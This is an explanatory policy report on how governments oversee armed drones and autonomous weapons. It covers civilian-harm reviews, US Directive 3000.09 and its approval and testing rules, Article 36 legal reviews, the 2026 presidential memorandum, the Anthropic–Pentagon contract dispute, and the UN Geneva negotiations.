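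The Intercept reports that the Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. Software could help by sorting reports and matching them to strike records. But it needs complete records, and the Pentagon has scrapped the database that would have held them.

In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. Hegseth had not approved this by the end of August, and no decision appears to have become public since. Federal law still requires both a civilian-casualty policy and the centre. The inspector general asked for a plan to comply with the law, but Colby's office replied that none was needed because the centre still had full-time staff. The office expects to finish reviewing the policy by the end of 2026.

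### Britain and other operators

In Britain, oversight from outside the armed forces comes mainly from Parliament. Its members can question ministers and its committees can take evidence, but in practice they cannot force the government to release targeting files. In August 2015 a British Reaper killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, before the House of Commons had approved strikes there. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the policy in 2016 and asked the government to clarify its legal basis. The Intelligence and Security Committee agreed in 2017 that Khan had been a serious threat, but complained that the government had withheld from it key documents given to ministers. In 2023 a House of Lords committee called for Parliament to have a central part in decisions about autonomous weapons.

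The Ministry of Defence reports some errors. In March 2018 a British Reaper attack in Syria killed a motorcyclist who rode into the target area in its last moments. The defence secretary told Parliament in May. For years this was the only civilian death the ministry acknowledged in an air campaign against Islamic State that used thousands of bombs and missiles. British crews may have been unusually careful, but the figure also depends on how the ministry counts. Video from above can show the death of someone in the open, but not of people inside a building that collapses.

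Other governments generally publish less. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* recounts that the Netherlands bombed a car-bomb factory in Iraq in 2015, setting off an explosion that killed at least 70 civilians, and that its responsibility became public only in 2019. In 2023, the Dutch and American governments founded an international group to share ways of reducing civilian harm. The United States did not attend the group's meeting in September 2026.

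Israeli drones killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen in April 2024. Israel published a summary of the incident within days and dismissed two officers, but such prompt accounts are rare. Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates do not appear to publish regular reviews of their drone strikes or describe who approves them, and neither do most countries that have bought Turkish or Chinese drones. When one of their strikes goes wrong, outsiders usually have to work out what happened from survivors, local reporters and fragments of the missile.

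## National and international rules on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. An armed drone is subject to the general law of armed conflict and to any rules its own government adds. The American rules are among the most detailed that any operator of medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones has published, so they are the best example of what a government can require of its own forces.

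### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the international talks in Geneva, the United States said that no single level suits every weapon and situation, and that human judgment does not require manual control.

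The directive's standard is looser than meaningful human control. It concerns what a weapon's design allows, so a weapon could comply even if its crew approves every alarm without looking. A commander can also exercise the judgement in advance by choosing an area and a target profile. The directive does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon, even one that targets people.

The directive also requires that trained operators can easily understand the controls, see the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off. It does not expressly require a force to show the crew the images behind a label. But the display's stated purpose is to help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets, which a crew can hardly do if it sees only a symbol.

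The directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft, or to munitions that an operator guides manually, including laser-guided ones. It therefore does not cover a Hellfire that a sensor operator steers onto the lorry, but it does cover software on an armed drone that finds targets and shows them to the crew. If the link failed and the aircraft kept the laser on the lorry by itself, nobody would be guiding the missile manually, so the exclusion would presumably no longer apply.

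The exclusion of unarmed aircraft matters more, because an unarmed drone could find lorries, rank them and pass their positions to a missile battery, and the directive would apply at most to the battery. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would close this gap.

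### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows human judgement, that the weapon will operate only within the intended time and area, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If later changes to the algorithms, targets or intended surroundings take the weapon outside its earlier approval, it needs both approvals again.

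The directive exempts four groups of weapons. Applied to a MALE drone, the rules work roughly like this:

| What the drone does | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks only vehicles that the crew has selected | no | semi-autonomous, provided that it has no mode intended for autonomous attacks |
| Attacks any lorry that fits a profile | yes | autonomous |
| Attacks lorries unless a supervisor objects | yes | autonomous, and not for defence |
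| Shoots down a missile flying at it, under supervision | no | exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles against materiel, meaning equipment |
| Jams a radar by itself | no | exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel |

The fourth exemption, which does not apply to drones, covers supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles, but only for intercepting attacks that are too fast or too numerous. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles lacks this limit. Read literally, it could cover a drone that attacks the battery that fired at it, since a launcher is equipment even though people operate it. The Pentagon may not read it that way, and an updated directive could easily rule out that interpretation.

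Commanders may not use a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously without specific approval, so changing a drone's orders can require senior officials' consent even if its software stays the same.

In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the Pentagon must still test the weapon and obey the law. The Pentagon is required by federal law to report its approvals to Congress each year, but it does not appear to publish a list of the weapons it has approved.

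### Testing without a pass mark

The testing duties apply to semi-autonomous weapons too, so they cover a drone whose crew approves every attack. Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, such as decoys. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour. After a weapon enters service, the armed forces must watch for changes in its software or surroundings that require more tests.

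These duties address several weaknesses of recognition software. A detector that recognises lorries on open ground but fails in woodland should not pass a realistic test for use in woodland. However, the directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires unintended attacks to be kept to "acceptable levels" and states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It tasks the under secretary for research and engineering with overseeing work on minimum reliability thresholds, but none appear to be public. It is therefore unclear whether the example detector, which wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in 100, would pass.

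The directive also requires tests before fielding that show engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Each change then needs tests to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features, which would be hard to keep up with if a supplier updated a drone's detector every few days. The Pentagon's testing office, which sets many of the standards, also has fewer people to do this work since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025.

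### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Russia and China are parties to the Protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the armed forces buy or modify.

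A legal review concerns a weapon's normal or expected use, since people can use almost any weapon unlawfully. Lawyers can answer most questions about a rifle by examining it, but for a drone that selects its own targets, the answer depends on where it flies. The example detector's alarms would mostly be wrong in ordinary traffic but mostly right on a road full of military vehicles, so a lawyer could reject the software for ordinary traffic and approve it for the military road. That approval is useful only if commanders know about the restriction and traffic on the road stays as expected.

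States that buy weapons must also review their legality under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Ukraine and Poland, both parties to the Protocol, have bought Bayraktar TB2s from Turkey, which is not a party. If a manufacturer adds automatic target selection to such a drone, the buyer's lawyers need test results that the manufacturer may regard as trade secrets. Article 36 does not require a seller to provide these results or a government to publish its review.

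Governments are also under pressure to review weapons faster. A Pentagon memorandum, reproduced in *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to be completed generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The memorandum does not apply to MALE drones. Ten days may be enough for a weapon whose components lawyers have already reviewed, but it would be very little time to review a drone that selects targets in several kinds of terrain.

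### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that.

The memorandum says the update should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it does not say what should happen to the standard of human judgement. It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Taken literally, that definition counts against letting a drone choose targets without a communications link, because nobody could then monitor or correct it. But the Pentagon could also read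 it as a design requirement, which a drone would meet if people could control it whenever the link worked.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to warn of the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the human judgement of commanders and operators (Gallego, 2026).

No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. Federal law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but that notice need not be public. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex. The 2023 version is therefore the latest that people outside the government can check, and they cannot say with confidence whether it still applies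 unchanged.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon had already made an unannounced change to its targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack. The version approved in April, which Bloomberg reviewed, describes current practice as having a human in the loop, "in which a human initiates actions". It envisions a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

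Other passages in the doctrine are more cautious and warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. The doctrine also says that AI-enhanced decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas that require clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes the future. However, the official did not say which decisions are critical, and the claim about striking targets can be right only if the Pentagon does not count the Patriot's automatic mode as AI.

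The April doctrine by itself changes nothing for a Reaper crew. It does not authorise any particular weapon, and a drone that started attacks under human monitoring would still need senior approval under the 2023 directive. But doctrine guides what officers plan and train for, so it may influence what the armed forces ask manufacturers to build.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed services (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). A 30 November memo sets targets of nominating a commander by 7 January and beginning initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

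The command is still a proposal. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president could create it under existing law, but the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate bill would create a similar command and give it authority over operational testing. The organisation responsible for fielding drones quickly would also judge whether they were ready, which is a reason to keep an independent testing office. None of these plans would change who may approve an attack.

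### Can a supplier set limits?

Anthropic, an American AI company, tried to restrict how the Pentagon used its models. According to Bloomberg, the company supplied AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons", and the company insisted that humans make the final decision to use force.

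On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions, including designating the company a supply-chain risk. The two sides then went to court.

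NSPM-11 made the Pentagon's side of the argument general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade AI that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people see the termination rule as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

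The government has a good argument against letting a company switch off software during a mission. If a detector stopped working while a crew was checking a street for children, people could die. It is also reasonable to say that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. But a contract term that forbids attacks without human approval lets the supplier tell the buyer before the sale what it thinks the software cannot safely do, without giving the supplier the power to switch the software off. Under an "any lawful use" policy, a company that insists on such a term may lose the contract to one that does not.

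A supplier of detectors for MALE drones could therefore refuse to sell them, but would have little control over how the Pentagon used them after a sale. It could still state in writing which terrain, weather and vehicle types its tests covered. That would not prevent misuse, but commanders who ignored the warning could not later claim ignorance. Congress could set limits that bind both the supplier and the Pentagon. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the full Congress must pass them before they become law.

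### The Geneva text of September 2026

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a proposal.

On 4 September 2026 the group of government experts adopted a report containing elements of a possible instrument, as its chair later told the United Nations committee preparing the next conference. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries involved at 128. The text is not binding. The experts were asked to agree on its contents without deciding whether they should become a treaty, a political declaration or something else.

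The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, omits the word "meaningful" from its wording on human control and uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Like the American phrase "appropriate levels" of human "judgment", this leaves a lot of room for interpretation, though it adds "control". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists an event during the September session whose title referred to the retreat from "meaningful".

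Paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft required human judgement and control and listed four measures for achieving them. The ICRC welcomed the measures as practical guidance. It also supported requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ban could restrict a drone over an inhabited district more than the wording on control would. A commander who cannot foresee which of thousands of passing vehicles the software will attack, or who will be standing beside them, can hardly claim to have anticipated the effects.

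The experts also settled on a working description of autonomous weapons. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) had noted that international forums used no agreed definition. Shortly before adoption, the chair explained that the new description depends on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. By contrast, the American directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to attack only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that could attack alone, but whose crew always approves its targets, may therefore be semi-autonomous under the directive and autonomous under the experts' description.

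The two texts agree on groups of targets. The chair said that people must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. A system that chooses among a class of objects is autonomous. Under both texts, this includes a system using a profile for "lorries with tubes".

### What governments and campaigners want

The United States and Russia oppose binding new rules. In 2023 the United States, Britain and five other countries proposed draft articles prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with existing law. The draft listed limits on targets, duration, area and scale as ways to keep other autonomous weapons lawful. The seven governments based these limits on existing law, though a careful commander would set similar ones for a drone. Russia has argued in successive papers that the law needs no additions and that each state should choose its own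 forms of human control.

In its 2022 policy on military AI, Britain opposes weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Because that lifecycle includes design and testing, the policy does not clearly require a person to approve each attack. Britain has also argued that existing law is sufficient.

China has called for a ban on only a very narrow group of weapons. Its 2018 position paper listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In a 2022 paper, it proposed banning weapons that have all five. A Wing Loong II drone that chose its own targets would not be banned if its crew could call it back.

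Turkey joined the September consensus but told the meeting, for the record, that the text creates no new legal obligations, that "must" refers only to duties a state already has, and that human control need not be constant or direct. It also said that paragraph 36 allows autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters a person has already authorised. This comes close to the permissive reading of meaningful human control. Turkey added that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. Without these, foreign buyers' lawyers would depend on what the manufacturer chooses to show them.

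The ICRC wants a binding treaty that goes further than the experts' text, and ICRC (2026) proposed adding a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations "a valuable framework". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Before the September session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

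### The votes in October and November

In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations. The opponents are isolated, but such a resolution cannot oblige any state to negotiate, and its supporters may still disagree about what a treaty should contain.

The treaty's members then met in Geneva for a five-day review conference, which ended early on 21 November. They gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could include a binding protocol, according to Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous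 weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. This majority could not overcome the opposition because decisions required consensus.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. After more than ten years of talks, the members have agreed to write an instrument, but the states that oppose a binding one can block it again in two years.

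Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. That would remove the veto, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and several of the main makers of MALE drones might stay out. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts, warned in ThePrint that "we will be overtaken by technological developments". The new mandate runs until late 2028, and the US Air Force hopes to field operational prototypes of the Massed Modular Aircraft by that year.

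### What the rules would require of one drone

The table applies the main rules and proposals to the lorry with the rocket launcher. The general law on distinction, proportionality and precautions applies in every case.

| Rule or proposal | The crew approves each lorry on live video | The link fails after the crew approves one lorry | The aircraft attacks any lorry that fits a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
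| Directive 3000.09 | tests and a legal review | the same, and the attack must keep to the intended time and area | also senior approval before development and fielding |
| Article 36, for parties to the Protocol | a legal review | the review must consider attacks without a link | the review must consider the traffic and people the aircraft will meet |
| Geneva text, not binding | human judgement is easy to show | Turkey's reading would allow it; a stricter reading might not | allowed only if people can anticipate and limit the effects |
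| China's proposed ban | does not apply | does not apply | applies only if the weapon has all five characteristics |
| ICRC's proposed treaty | does not apply, as people select the target | probably does not apply | permitted only for objects that are military by nature |

The ICRC's proposal would change the profile most. A purpose-built rocket launcher is military by nature, but a farmer's lorry fitted with launch tubes is a military objective only because of how someone is using it. Under the proposal, the drone could attack the launcher without further approval, but a person would have to select the lorry as a target. Software that detects two long vehicles with tubes may not be able to distinguish them, so a cautious commander would have to require approval for both.

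Neither Directive 3000.09 nor Article 36 sets a limit on false alarms or a minimum time for a crew to check one. Two air forces could therefore pass their reviews with the same drone, even if one gave its crews live video and three minutes to check each alarm and the other gave them a symbol and ten seconds.
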